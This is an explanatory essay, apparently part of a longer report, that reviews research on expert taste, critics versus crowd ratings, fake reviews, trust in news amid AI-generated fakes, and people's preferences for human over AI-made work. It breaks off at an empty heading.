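A judge with a palate as delicate as those in Hume's barrel story should at least give the same wine the same mark twice. In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, Robert Hodgson (2008) tested this with 65 to 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four tasted a flight of 30 wines, without knowing that three of the glasses came from the same bottle.

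Only about 10 per cent of the judges put all three glasses of the same wine in a single medal group. Another 10 per cent sometimes rated the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than wines they liked.

The test put judges under harsher conditions than most critics face. Tasting thirty wines in a row probably dulls the palate, while a critic writing a guide can open a second bottle or come back the next day. Hume said a judge should examine an important work more than once. Still, these judges were experts whom a major competition trusted to award medals, and a shopper who sees a gold medal on a label doesn't know how many wines the judge had already tasted.

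This inconsistency is a good argument for Hume's joint verdict. Suppose a judge's score for the same wine typically varies by 4 points from one tasting to the next. If four judges make unrelated errors, their average score will typically vary by only 2 points, because averaging n independent scores divides the random error by the square root of n. With a hundred judges, it would vary by 0.4. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that the judges share, though. If all hundred learned to prefer heavy, oaky wines, their average score will still favor those wines.

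A crowd rating from thousands of ordinary drinkers can be steadier than a score from a panel of four experts, even if each drinker is less careful. Whether it is also the better guide depends on whether the buyer wants what most people enjoy.

### Does picking a hit show good taste?

A record executive or critic may claim to have good taste because they spotted several stars early. This resembles the track records that Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence. But it is evidence of taste only if the best songs tend to become hits for reasons a good judge could have recognised in advance.

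In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a site for teenagers, to a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors could listen to songs, rate them from one to five stars and download any they wanted. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were split into eight "worlds" and also saw how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started from zero downloads, so the researchers could compare how popular the same songs became in each.

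In every world where people could see the download counts, popular songs were more popular and unpopular ones less popular than among people choosing independently. The hits also differed from one world to another. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them in a grid. The best songs, those that independent listeners downloaded most, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

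Salganik and colleagues suggest that professionals fail to predict hits because social influence makes the outcome partly random, not because they are bad judges. By the same reasoning, professionals who do predict hits may have been lucky. The experiment included no experts, so it can't show how well they would have done, and it measured quality by the same teenagers' taste. But it shows that past successes are weaker evidence in music than in medicine, because the same song could have flopped in another world.

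In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, researchers inverted the popularity chart so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. A critic or curator with a large audience can therefore build an impressive track record from predictions that come true because people hear them.

Spotify's playlists show how much curators can affect what people listen to. *Platforms, Power, and Promotion* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2020) measured how much a song's daily streams rose when a popular playlist added it and fell when the playlist dropped it. A place on Today's Top Hits, a playlist chosen by Spotify's staff that had 18.5 million followers, raised a song's total by almost 20 million streams, nearly a quarter of what songs on the list typically received. An earlier version of the study, *Platforms, Promotion,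 and Product Discovery* (2018), valued such a place at between $116,000 and $163,000.

Songs on Today's Top Hits are usually well known before they're added, so Aguiar and Waldfogel also looked at New Music Friday, a weekly list of 50 new songs that differs between countries. They compared how the same songs did in countries where they ranked differently, and estimated that first place on the American list added about 14 million streams.

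These numbers measure power, which may have little to do with taste. Anyone can publish a playlist on Spotify, but the company's staff curated 24 of the 25 most-followed playlists. The staff also try songs on smaller playlists and promote the songs that do well, so some of what looks like good taste reflects what listeners have already played. Twenty years earlier, many separate radio programmers and shop managers made these decisions, so if one disliked a song, another could still choose it.

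An editor's employer may have its own preferences, too. In *Platform Power Struggle*, Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen report that the share of Spotify's new-music promotion going to independent labels rose from 38 per cent in late 2017 to 55 per cent in early 2020. Compared with playlists run by the major labels, Spotify's playlists promoted new independent songs more than the songs' later success justified. The editors may have been more adventurous than listeners. But the change also helps explain why a smaller share of Spotify's royalties went to the major labels, and a listener can't tell whether an editor chose a song out of enthusiasm or to strengthen the company's bargaining position.

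### What the internet did to critics

People who expect AI to make critics more important can test that prediction against the last time culture became much more abundant. American publishers released about 80,000 books in 2000. By 2012, there were 100,000 new titles in hardback and another 280,000 as ebooks, not counting many self-published ones. If abundance sends people back to experts, professional reviewers should have become much more useful to readers.

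In *Digitization and Pre-purchase Information*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2021) compared what readers gained from professional reviews and from Amazon's star ratings. They followed daily sales ranks for 10,641 titles in 2018 on Amazon's American, Canadian and British sites. They measured a review's effect by looking for a sudden jump in sales when it appeared. For star ratings, they compared the same book across the three sites, where its rating could change at different times.

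A New York Times review raised a book's sales by 55 per cent over the next five days, and by about 80 per cent if the newspaper also recommended the book. Over the whole year, the gain was 2.8 per cent. A star rating 10 per cent higher, such as 4.4 instead of 4, went with sales about 6 per cent higher. For a single title, a professional review had about twice the effect of the star rating.

The study then converted these effects into money. Suppose a novel costs $15 and a reader would get $20 of pleasure from it but expects only $12. Without advice, the reader doesn't buy it and misses a gain of $5, so advice that corrects the mistake is worth $5. Across the market, professional reviews were worth $3.18 million to readers in 2018, and Amazon's star ratings were worth $35.83 million, about eleven times as much.

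The crowd won because it covered far more books. Nearly all the titles in the study had a star rating by the end of the year, while only a few per cent of new books get a prominent review. Critics could not keep up because each book takes days to read. The trade magazine Publishers Weekly reviewed 6,808 books in 2000 and 5,693 in 2018, although publishers were releasing far more books by then. A crowd grows with the number of readers, so it can cover a growing supply of books, which a newspaper's staff can't.

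The calculation leans towards the crowd in one respect. To estimate how wrong readers would have been without the stars, Reimers and Waldfogel treat a book's star rating as its true quality, so the crowd cannot be mistaken. On this measure, a critic who persuades a few thousand people to read a difficult book that most readers would give three stars adds little, and the pleasure of reading the review adds nothing. But even if readers without Amazon could each have consulted ten friends who had read the book, the stars would still have been worth about six times as much as the reviews.

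Critics kept their influence over sales of the books they reviewed. Reimers and Waldfogel studied weekly sales of the New York Times's "notable books" from 2004 to 2018 and found that the effect of a review was roughly constant until 2016, then more than doubled. They suggest that the increase may be explained by the newspaper's digital readership, which grew from about 100,000 digital-only subscribers in 2011 to over 2.5 million by late 2018. The Washington Post's reviews, by contrast, had a negligible effect on sales.

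The experience of the early internet supports a narrow version of Mukunda's forecast. One famous institution kept its authority and may have gained some, but most of the new demand for guidance went to strangers' ratings. As the number of items grew, the advantage went to whoever could judge the most of them at an acceptable standard. If software can now read every book that comes out, this pattern puts human critics at a disadvantage.

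### Would fake reviews bring the critics back?

Language models have weakened the crowd's main advantage by making fake reviews easy to produce. In 2018, critics provided only about an eleventh of the benefit that star ratings did, so fake reviews would have to destroy roughly nine-tenths of the ratings' value before the two were equally useful. They could destroy more than that, because readers who still trust a corrupted rating will buy bad books.

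Fake ratings should do much more damage when a book has few honest ones. Suppose a mediocre book has 980 honest ratings averaging 3.5 stars, and its author buys 20 five-star fakes. The average rises only to 3.53. If the book had only 20 honest ratings, the same fakes would raise it to 4.25. Instead of a simple average, Amazon uses a formula that gives weight to signs of authenticity such as a verified purchase, which makes fakes more expensive, though a determined author can still buy 20 copies of a cheap ebook.

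Fake ratings therefore do most harm to obscure books, which professional critics rarely review. A reader who stops trusting the stars on a self-published thriller can't turn to the New York Times, which reviews only about 2,000 new titles a year. The reader might ask a friend, follow a newsletter that specialises in thrillers or buy another book by an author they already know. Sticking to familiar authors would hurt unknown writers, just as capable newcomers lost out on Freelancer.com.

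In music, some listeners seem to want a person to choose for them. Hypebot's *Yes, Human Curation Still Matters for Real Fans* (2026), by Laura Fisher of the market-research firm MIDiA, points to a rising audience for BBC Radio 6 Music and to Spotify's decision to put its New Music Friday curators on camera. The online radio station NTS has helped design a small, screenless player that streams NTS's channels by default. One of its makers compares this to omakase, the Japanese custom of letting the chef decide what to serve.

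Fisher gives few figures, and the article is about "superfans", who care about discovering music and miss the stories that radio presenters told about it. Fisher says passive listeners quickly outnumbered superfans on streaming services. The superfans' complaint is also mainly about playlists without context, so it would apply even if humans had made every track.

### Is taste the skill that machines lack?

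By 2026 many people in technology were describing taste as the human skill that would remain valuable once machines could make anything. In *Taste and the End of Scarcity*, an essay for Harvard's public health school, Ellison Carter extends the idea from art to technical work. When engineers struggled to find any design that worked, they had little room to ask which was best. Software can now produce dozens of designs in an afternoon, so Carter argues that the main task becomes choosing among them, which takes a practised sense of what suits the people affected.

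Carter admits to being less certain about this than about almost anything else in the series, and the word "taste" does seem to cover too much. A scientist telling a community about a pollution risk needs judgement to balance accuracy against clarity, but can later ask whether residents understood the warning and acted on it. A music critic has no such check. Carter answers Bourdieu's objection by saying that professionals must test their choices in public, in front of the people who will live with them.

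*Beyond slop, taste, and AI moral panic*, an essay on the website of the technology venture-capital firm a16z crypto, criticizes the debate for using "taste" to mean several different things, some of which machines threaten more than others. If taste means applying stable criteria, a model can learn it from examples, as it could learn what makes a chair look Bauhaus. The essay argues that taste cannot mean predicting hits, because the music experiment showed how much success depends on social influence.

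On this view, position and training are the remaining reasons to follow a person's taste. The sociologist Ron Burt found that the most innovative employees in companies tended to be those with contacts in otherwise separate groups. a16z crypto suggests that a tastemaker may similarly be someone who moves between groups and notices what one could use from another. A language model knows many groups only through text, so it misses whatever nobody wrote down. This argument is plausible for a club promoter or a fashion scout but less convincing for a book critic, whose material is all on the page. a16z crypto also concedes that Burt studied careers, not culture.

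Hodgson's results show why researchers need to be careful when they compare a model's verdicts with an expert's. Suppose a wine judge scores the same wines twice, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A model that had learned the judge's settled opinion of every wine would reach a correlation of only about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with either set, because the rest of the variation is random. That is still higher than 0.5, so a model can match an expert's scores more closely than the expert's own second scores do, without perceiving anything the expert missed.

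A model that learns from critics' past verdicts will also learn their prejudices. If reviewers have favoured novels about people like themselves, a model that matches their verdicts will favour those novels too. This is an awkward consequence of Weatherby's point that language models already contain human judgements of taste. Hume thought that the rules of art were only generalisations from what had pleased people so far, and that a writer such as Ariosto could break them and still delight readers. A model that has learned these generalisations may therefore be least reliable when judging the rare work that will change them.

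Taste in research ideas should be easier to test, because someone can try the idea and see what happens. In a fair test, a model and some experienced scientists would choose between proposals before anyone had run the experiments, and researchers would then carry out all the proposals, including the rejected ones. Counting later citations would be easier but less informative. Scientists see which papers their colleagues cite, just as visitors to the music site saw which songs others had downloaded, so a model that predicts citations may be predicting popularity rather than quality.

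Even if human taste keeps its value, people have to acquire it somewhere. The a16z crypto essay describes how its writer learned to edit as a junior at Princeton University Press, by photocopying manuscripts that a senior editor had marked in green ink and reading the marks while the machine ran. Firms that give such chores to software may save money but later have nobody to promote. The essay suggests having beginners correct an AI's drafts under supervision instead. This might work, but a beginner who sees only competent drafts would miss some of the comparison between good and bad work that Hume thought every judge needed.

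## Do people turn to trusted sources when fakes multiply?

As more books became available online, readers got more help from strangers' star ratings than from professional critics. Fake news may instead lead people to look for a source they trust, because believing a false report that their bank is failing could cost them their savings, while a dull novel only wastes an evening. They could also decide that nothing online is worth believing.

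Filipe Campante, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, expected fakes to help trusted sources. According to beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*, he reasoned that if trustworthiness "becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable". To test whether people would pay more for news they trust after seeing how hard it is to tell real from fake, he and three colleagues ran an experiment on readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected Munich newspaper with about 285,000 online subscribers. One colleague, Felix Hagemeister, works for the newspaper.

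### A quiz about fake pictures

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides from July 2026, describes an experiment in which 17,199 readers took one of two short quizzes between 25 February and 9 March 2025. The newspaper offered the quizzes by email and in a pop-up window on its website, and a computer randomly assigned each reader to one of them. One group saw three pairs of pictures and had to say whether AI had generated the left one, the right one, both or neither. The control group saw three pairs of similar but real pictures and had to say which countries they came from.

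Readers who took the AI quiz got 28 per cent of the questions right, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers. Those who took the control quiz got 88 per cent right. Both groups spent about four minutes on the task.

Afterwards, the readers who had taken the AI quiz were 0.31 standard deviations more concerned about misinformation than the control group. That was only about 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 6, but the control group already averaged about 5.5, so concern had little room to rise.

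They also trusted every outlet in the survey slightly less, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung, the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF, the tabloid Bild, Instagram, TikTok and X. The Süddeutsche Zeitung's average trust rating was 2.91 out of 3 in the control group, and the AI quiz lowered it by about 0.02.

The slides report a fall in trust of 0.05 standard deviations, while the working paper of the same title by Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) reported 0.1. The two figures may describe different measures. In the slides' detailed results, trust in each outlet fell by 0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations, but a combined index fell by about 0.09. The fall is small on either measure. The other main results barely changed between the two versions.

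Readers' answers did not support Campante's hunch about payment. Both groups said they were willing to pay the same amount, but the two groups behaved differently.

### What the readers did next

The researchers could link about 6,000 of the quiz-takers to the newspaper's records of what they read. Over the next three days, those who had taken the AI quiz made 2.5 per cent more visits to its pages than the control group. The average reader already made almost five visits a day, so this is about one extra visit every nine days. After the first five days, the difference shrank and the researchers could no longer distinguish it from chance.

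The extra visits seem to have gone mainly to articles on politics and economics, although that estimate is imprecise for readers as a whole. Visits to articles about sports and AI did not rise, which counts against the idea that the quiz simply entertained people or made them curious about its subject.

The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, about 4.1 per cent of the control group had cancelled, compared with 2.9 per cent of those who took the four-minute AI quiz. The slides and the working paper both describe this as a drop of about a third in cancellations. The researchers estimate that keeping these subscribers would bring the newspaper an extra €456,000 a year.

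But cancellations are rare, so the result depends on few people. With roughly 3,000 subscribers in each group, the difference comes to about 37 subscriptions. Given the usual margin of error, the true effect could be anywhere between 0.3 and 2.1 percentage points. The quiz probably helped keep subscribers, but the share of cancellations it prevented could be well below a third or somewhat above it.

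It is also hard to explain why the effect lasted. Cancellations were about 30 per cent lower at two months and still that much lower at five, long after reading had gone back to normal. Worry about fakes does not seem to have lasted either. In February 2026, a follow-up survey of a different sample of 1,683 people found no effect on concern about misinformation or on trust in any outlet, though it was precise enough to detect an effect on concern as large as the original one.

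Subscribers may have kept paying after they stopped worrying. Someone who subscribes to a newspaper to have something to check when in doubt can leave the subscription running and forget why they started it. Campante and colleagues did not test this explanation, and with so few cancellations, chance may account for part of the pattern.

### How can demand rise while trust falls?

Campante and colleagues explain their results with a model in which readers want accurate reports and care how each outlet compares with the others. Demand for an outlet falls as the noise in its reports, measured by their variance (average squared error), rises. Fakes add the same amount of noise, Δ, to every outlet, because any editor or user can fall for one. A trustworthy outlet can remove a share α of the added noise, for example by finding out who took a photograph before publishing it, so its noise rises by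 only (1 − α)Δ.

Suppose a newspaper and a social media feed both report the size of demonstrations. The newspaper is typically off by 1,000 people and the feed by 2,000, so their variances, counting in thousands, are 1 and 4. Suppose readers divide their attention in proportion to each outlet's precision, which is one divided by its variance. The newspaper's precision is 1 and the feed's is 0.25, so the newspaper gets 80 per cent of readers' attention.

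Now fakes add noise with a variance of 4 to both the feed and the newspaper. The feed removes none of this noise, so its variance rises to 8. The newspaper's variance depends on how much of the noise it removes.

| Share of added noise the newspaper removes | Newspaper's variance | Newspaper's share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 62% |
| 50% | 3 | 73% |
| 75% | 2 | 80% |
| 90% | 1.4 | 85% |

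If the newspaper removes none of the noise, it loses readers to the feed, because both are now so unreliable that its old advantage matters less. If it removes 90 per cent, it gains readers even though its reports are worse than before, and those readers would be right to read it more while trusting it less.

The newspaper breaks even at 75 per cent. With this rule for dividing attention, its share rises only if:

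α > 1 − (newspaper's original variance ÷ feed's original variance)

This condition depends only on how accurate the outlets were beforehand, not on the number of fakes. A more accurate newspaper has to remove a larger share of the noise, because it has a larger advantage to lose. If the newspaper's original variance had been 0.4 instead of 1, it would have had to remove more than 90 per cent of the noise.

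The threshold depends on how readers compare the two variances. If they cared about the difference rather than the ratio, the newspaper would gain by removing even a little of the noise. The model in the slides seems closer to the ratio rule, because its demand for good outlets falls when everyone's noise rises equally, and only "sufficiently" trustworthy outlets gain.

A larger share of attention also does not guarantee more readers. In the example, the newspaper's share rises from 80 to 85 per cent when it removes 90 per cent of the noise. If fakes also led people to spend over 6 per cent less time on news overall, the newspaper would lose readers.

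The model also assumes that readers know which outlet removes the noise. In practice, readers cannot see α, only a photograph and its publisher's name, so an outlet that merely looks careful would attract the same readers as a careful one until somebody exposed it. In an extension of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on checking. Those that were already better spend more and can charge higher prices, which would reward honest work provided readers notice it.

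### Staying with a source and turning to one

About 94 per cent of the quiz-takers in the experiment already subscribed to the newspaper, and they gave it almost the highest possible rating for trust. The cancellation results cover only subscribers. They show that a reminder about fakes helps a trusted newspaper keep its readers, but not that people without a trusted newspaper go and find one.

The quiz also didn't expose readers to a flood of fakes. It reminded them that fakes exist, but the quality of the Süddeutsche Zeitung and everything else they read didn't change. In a real flood, the newspaper might publish a fake photograph itself, and trust might then fall by much more than 0.02 points. The experiment therefore gives some evidence of how readers react to a warning, but none of how much noise a newspaper can remove.

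The warning also came from the newspaper, so readers may have felt grateful to an outlet that admitted how hard the problem was and offered some practice with it. If so, the benefit would go to whoever runs the quiz, and readers who took it on Instagram might have thought better of Instagram. The control quiz does not rule this out, because it came from the newspaper too but did not offer this kind of help. Testing the same quiz under another organisation's name would separate the two explanations.

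Most of the additional visits came from heavy readers, who were already making more than eleven visits a day. Light readers, who visited about once every three days, became just as worried about misinformation but did not measurably change how often they visited. They visited so rarely that a rise of 2.5 per cent would have been far too small for the researchers to detect, so the experiment cannot show whether they ignored the warning or responded in the same proportion as everybody else.

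The quiz may also have had the largest effect on subscribers who had not read much about politics. Their visits rose by about 3.4 per cent, and they were 1.7 percentage points more likely to keep their subscriptions. The estimates for keen readers of politics were at most about half as large and could be due to chance, as could the difference between the two groups. If the difference is real, a likely reason is that people who follow politics closely had already heard plenty about fakes, and the quiz did raise their concern by less.

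The researchers have since run a larger trial with the newspaper. Its registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante and colleagues, 2025), describes splitting about 150,000 subscribers into three groups, up from an initial plan of 100,000 subscribers. One group received an email with a link to an article, with a quiz, on how to recognise deepfakes (realistic fake videos). Another received a link to a different article, and the third received no email. The trial ended on 1 October 2025, and the July 2026 slides do not report its results.

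This design should show what happens when a newspaper warns all its subscribers, including those who would never choose to take a quiz. But many people do not open such emails. If one in ten did, and the article worked as well on them as the first quiz had, cancellations across the whole group would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points. A drop that small would be hard to detect even with 50,000 people in each group. The trial included only existing subscribers, so it could not show whether fakes bring in new readers.

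### Does a warning make people doubt everything?

Warning people about fakes might also make them stop believing true reports. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. Some participants watched a two-minute video that showed how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a fake news story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. Others watched a video about using the same tools to make art, in this case a poem and picture of a car made of potatoes. A control group watched nothing.

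All participants then saw eight headlines with pictures, four genuine and four AI-generated and false, and said whether each event had really happened. People who had seen the video about fake news had 1.16 times the control group's odds of calling a story fake. If the control group called 52 per cent of the stories fake, for instance, the other group would have called about 56 per cent fake.

People who watched the video became more suspicious of true and false stories alike, so it did not make them better at telling the two apart. Every group did only slightly better than chance. When the researchers asked for comments, most viewers said that the video scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe.

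This kind of doubt does more harm when most news is true. Suppose somebody reads 95 true stories and 5 false ones, and a warning makes them 4 percentage points more likely to reject each one. On average, they will reject 3.8 more true stories and only 0.2 more false ones, which leaves them worse off than if they had not been warned.

But the effect was small and somewhat uncertain. Tulin and colleagues separately measured each person's general tendency to answer "fake", and the three groups did not differ reliably. The people who watched the video about art also did not differ reliably from either of the other groups, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the warning rather than from seeing what the tools could do.

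The Canadian and German results are compatible. Both experiments found that a warning makes people slightly more doubtful of everything, including sources that deserve trust. The Canadian experiment could not show what people did next, because participants had to judge the headlines in front of them without checking elsewhere. The German researchers followed participants over the next few months and found that some of the doubters read more of the newspaper they already had. A Canadian with no such newspaper might only have become more doubtful.

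### What people use and trust

Surveys of the general public suggest that the newspaper's subscribers are unusual. The Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford surveys news audiences in dozens of countries every year. In its Digital News Report 2026, 37 per cent of people said they trust most news most of the time, the lowest figure since 2015. More people now get news from social media and video platforms than from news organisations' own websites and apps. If fakes were sending large numbers of people back to established outlets, trust in news and use of those websites and apps should be rising.

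They do not rule out such an effect, since trust has many other causes. A person may also trust news in general less while still trusting one newspaper, as the model predicts. The 2026 report offers some support for this, because trust in the most widely used news brands has held up better than trust in news as a whole. But people may use those brands because they trust them, and those who lost trust in a brand may have stopped using it.

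The report also found that 27 per cent of people get news from news creators, individuals who present news to their own followers on platforms such as YouTube and TikTok. Many of that 27 per cent presumably also read or watch established outlets. The creators include experienced journalists who have left newspapers and people who have never checked a story. Following a creator fits step 3 of the argument, since followers choose a person before a story, and step 4, since the creator is human. But the figure measures where people get news, so it doesn't show that fakes drove them to creators or that they believe what creators tell them.

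AI chatbots are a smaller but growing source of news. The share of people who use them for news each week rose from 7 to 10 per cent in a year, according to *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, The Decoder's summary of the report. Only 1 per cent call a chatbot their main source. Use is highest among people aged 18 to 24, at 17 per cent, and self-described news lovers, at 18 per cent. People at the political extremes also use chatbots for news more than average.

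Twenty per cent of people trust news from chatbots, compared with 37 per cent who trust news in general. Among people who use chatbots for news, 44 per cent trust it, compared with 17 per cent of those who don't use them. Using chatbots may make people trust them more, or people who already trust them may be more likely to use them. Either way, the low overall figure mostly reflects the opinions of people who don't use chatbots for news.

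Some people turn to chatbots for help that, according to the argument, they would seek from a trusted human. A third of those who get news from chatbots use them to check whether a source is reliable, though that is only about 3 per cent of everyone surveyed. This use is especially common where the press is less free, as in Hong Kong and Turkey, and where people have little trust in the news, as in Hungary and Romania. People in these places are judging the source, as expected in step 3, but with a machine's help. Step 4 may therefore be weakest where trustworthy human sources are hardest to find.

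In a survey, only 4 per cent of people said they often or always click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19 per cent for search engines. The 4 per cent is a share of all respondents, most of whom never use a chatbot for news. If about a tenth do, as many as two-fifths of those users could be clicking through regularly, so the figure does not establish The Decoder's conclusion that almost nobody does. People who click through from a chatbot are also more likely than search users to do so to verify a fact or look into the source, which suggests that chatbots may sometimes send doubtful readers back to a newspaper.

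In 2025, the Reuters Institute asked people where they would go to check an online story they suspected was false. The most common answer was a news source they already trusted. Campante and colleagues cite this question in their slides and suggest that their own findings have broader implications for the role of experts. People don't always do what they say they would do in surveys, but the subscribers' behaviour is consistent with this answer.

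### Outlets, individuals or nobody

People who worry about fakes are most likely to turn to a trusted outlet if they already have one. They know its name, have an account and can easily read another article. This supports Mukunda's prediction that trust will return to institutions, but only among people who already relied on them. An outlet can benefit from their loyalty even while the wider public trusts the news less.

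It is harder to say who turns to individuals. Many people follow creators, but no experiment here tested whether a warning about fakes sends people to them, and such a warning might well put people off. If viewers come to doubt even familiar faces, as Mukunda expects, they may believe a clip only when it appears on an account they already follow. Fakes could therefore help creators with an established following and hurt those trying to build one.

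These studies provide even less evidence about trust in specialist experts. A newspaper checks whether an event happened and often relies on outside experts to explain it. A reader who keeps a subscription because photographs have become unreliable may still ignore the epidemiologist the newspaper quotes.

People who withdraw from the news are the hardest to study because they don't take part in quizzes run by newspapers. The German experiment found no sign that a warning drove subscribers away, and even light readers did not visit measurably less. The Canadian participants who said they no longer knew what to believe are a better guide to the risk, but nobody followed them to see whether they gave up on the news. To find out, researchers would have to warn people who have no trusted outlet, then track what they read, whom they watch and whether they ask a chatbot, long enough to see whether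 they stop looking for information altogether.

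## Do people prefer human work and advice to a machine's?

Someone who no longer knows which photographs to believe could turn to a newspaper, a friend or a chatbot, so worry about fakes does not by itself lead people to human sources. Step 4 of the argument, that people choose human sources, depends on what they prefer when a machine is also available. Asking people what they prefer isn't enough, because they may say they value human work but fail to recognise it, or recognise it and still take the machine's version because it is free. Experiments provide better evidence when researchers reveal, hide or change the name of the maker and observe what people choose.

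### Prints, stories and photographs

Imas's forecast that people will keep paying for human involvement draws on an experiment with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for physical art prints. The descriptions of the prints varied in how much AI had contributed. Imas reports that being the only copy instead of one of many added 44 per cent to the value of human-made art but only 21 per cent to the value of AI-made art. He attributes the difference to people seeing anything AI helped to make as something that could always be made again.

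These percentages measure the value of exclusivity. They don't show how much more people would pay for human art overall, because the two kinds of print may have started from different prices. They also concern objects that can be one of a kind. A doctor's advice about a rash isn't more useful just because nobody else received it, and a critic usually writes for thousands of people.

Labels affect opinions of creative work more generally. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* describes 16 experiments in which 27,491 people rated creative writing lower if they believed that AI had written it or helped to write it. Participants read the same text in either case, so the results don't measure how good AI writing is, as Raj, one of the researchers, told PsyPost in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That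 AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that earlier studies found the same penalty for visual art and poetry, even though participants were little better than chance at telling whether a person or AI had made the work.

People may rate a story lower when they know AI wrote it, yet still be willing to pay as much to read it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. They told half of the readers that ChatGPT had written it and let the others believe that Brown had. Midway through the story, they asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each reader would give up, or how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending. Readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower but offered almost exactly as much money and work. Knowing about the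 AI made little difference to the offers even among the 37 per cent who said they would pay more for human writing.

The result is weaker evidence against a human premium than it seems. Among all the readers, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer about 4.8 cents higher. A fall of 0.28 standard deviations should therefore have cut the average offer by only about 1.3 cents, which is probably too little for the experiment to detect. The readers were also halfway through and may have wanted to know what happened, whereas someone browsing in a bookshop might put an AI-written novel back without opening it.

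### When nobody can tell

News readers often don't know whether a picture is real, even when it's labelled. For the Warwick working paper *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (2025), Adena, Alabrese and colleagues showed 2,870 UK adults a genuine article from The Conversation about protests in California, with either the original agency photograph or a closely matched AI image. They then offered everyone the outlet's weekly newsletter and asked whether the picture was AI-generated.

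| Picture | Readers who thought it was AI-generated | Readers who wanted the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph, with credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, with label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Neither the AI image nor the label measurably changed demand for the newsletter, although the experiment could only rule out average differences larger than about 5.5 to 7.8 percentage points. Nearly half of the readers shown the real photograph without a credit thought it was AI-generated, and nearly half of those shown a labelled AI image thought it was real.

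Adena and colleagues then separated readers who had judged the picture correctly from those who had not. Among those who were wrong, demand for the newsletter was about 10 points higher with the AI image than with the photograph. Among those who were right, it was about 10 points lower. Both results reflect a stronger demand among readers who believed the picture was real. Readers who were wrong about the AI image thought it was real, while those who were wrong about the photograph thought it was AI-generated, so the higher demand in this group doesn't show that a newspaper would gain by using AI images secretly. Once the researchers took readers' beliefs into account, the picture's true origin made no difference.

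The belief may not have caused the demand, either. Readers said whether they wanted the newsletter before they answered the question about the picture, and those who disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect that the picture was AI-generated. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) describes a similar problem in art. Without labels, people tend to credit the works they like to humans, which could mean that they prefer human work or that they assume good work is human. The newsletter experiment provides some cleaner evidence because the researchers assigned its labels at random. Readers whom the AI label led to think the picture was AI-generated rated the outlet's quality lower, but the estimate for newsletter demand was too imprecise to show whether the belief affected it.

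People may also prefer human work only when they are reminded that machine-made work exists. Columbia Business School describes research in which people valued human-made art more when they saw it beside art labelled as AI-made, but not when nobody mentioned AI. In an earlier experiment with Airbnb profiles, Jakesch and colleagues found that people trusted supposedly AI-written profiles less only if they thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. A human label could therefore become more valuable as machine-made work becomes more common, but only if readers notice it and believe it. The credit under the photograph persuaded only about 4 readers in 100.

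### From algorithm aversion to algorithm appreciation

Psychologists studied how people respond to machine advice well before chatbots became popular, and their findings seemed to conflict. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) summarises the main ones. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion", in which people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake discounted its advice even when it outperformed humans. In 2019, Logg and colleagues described "algorithm appreciation", in which people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person. That same year, Luo and colleagues reported that a sales chatbot sold as much as professional salespeople, but purchases fell when it disclosed that it was a machine.

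*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) tried to explain the conflict with a meta-analysis, combining the results of 163 earlier studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured AI, by 0.27 standard deviations, when they thought it was more capable than humans and didn't think the task needed a personal approach. If either condition wasn't met, they favoured humans by 0.50 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, this means that a randomly chosen rating of the human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 64 per cent of the time. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people preferred AI for sales forecasts but were reluctant to rely on it to diagnose skin cancer or recommend films, even though it had proved at least as good as humans at both, because they wanted someone to treat them as individuals.

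Both conditions depend on how people see AI, so they can change. A patient who thinks software treats everyone alike may feel differently about a chatbot that remembers their last operation. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined two decades of consumer experiments and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. This aversion had almost disappeared in the most recent years, especially in judgements of competence, and was smaller in more realistic settings. Much of the older evidence for a preference for humans may therefore describe people's first reactions to an unfamiliar technology.

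### Trusting an adviser and following one

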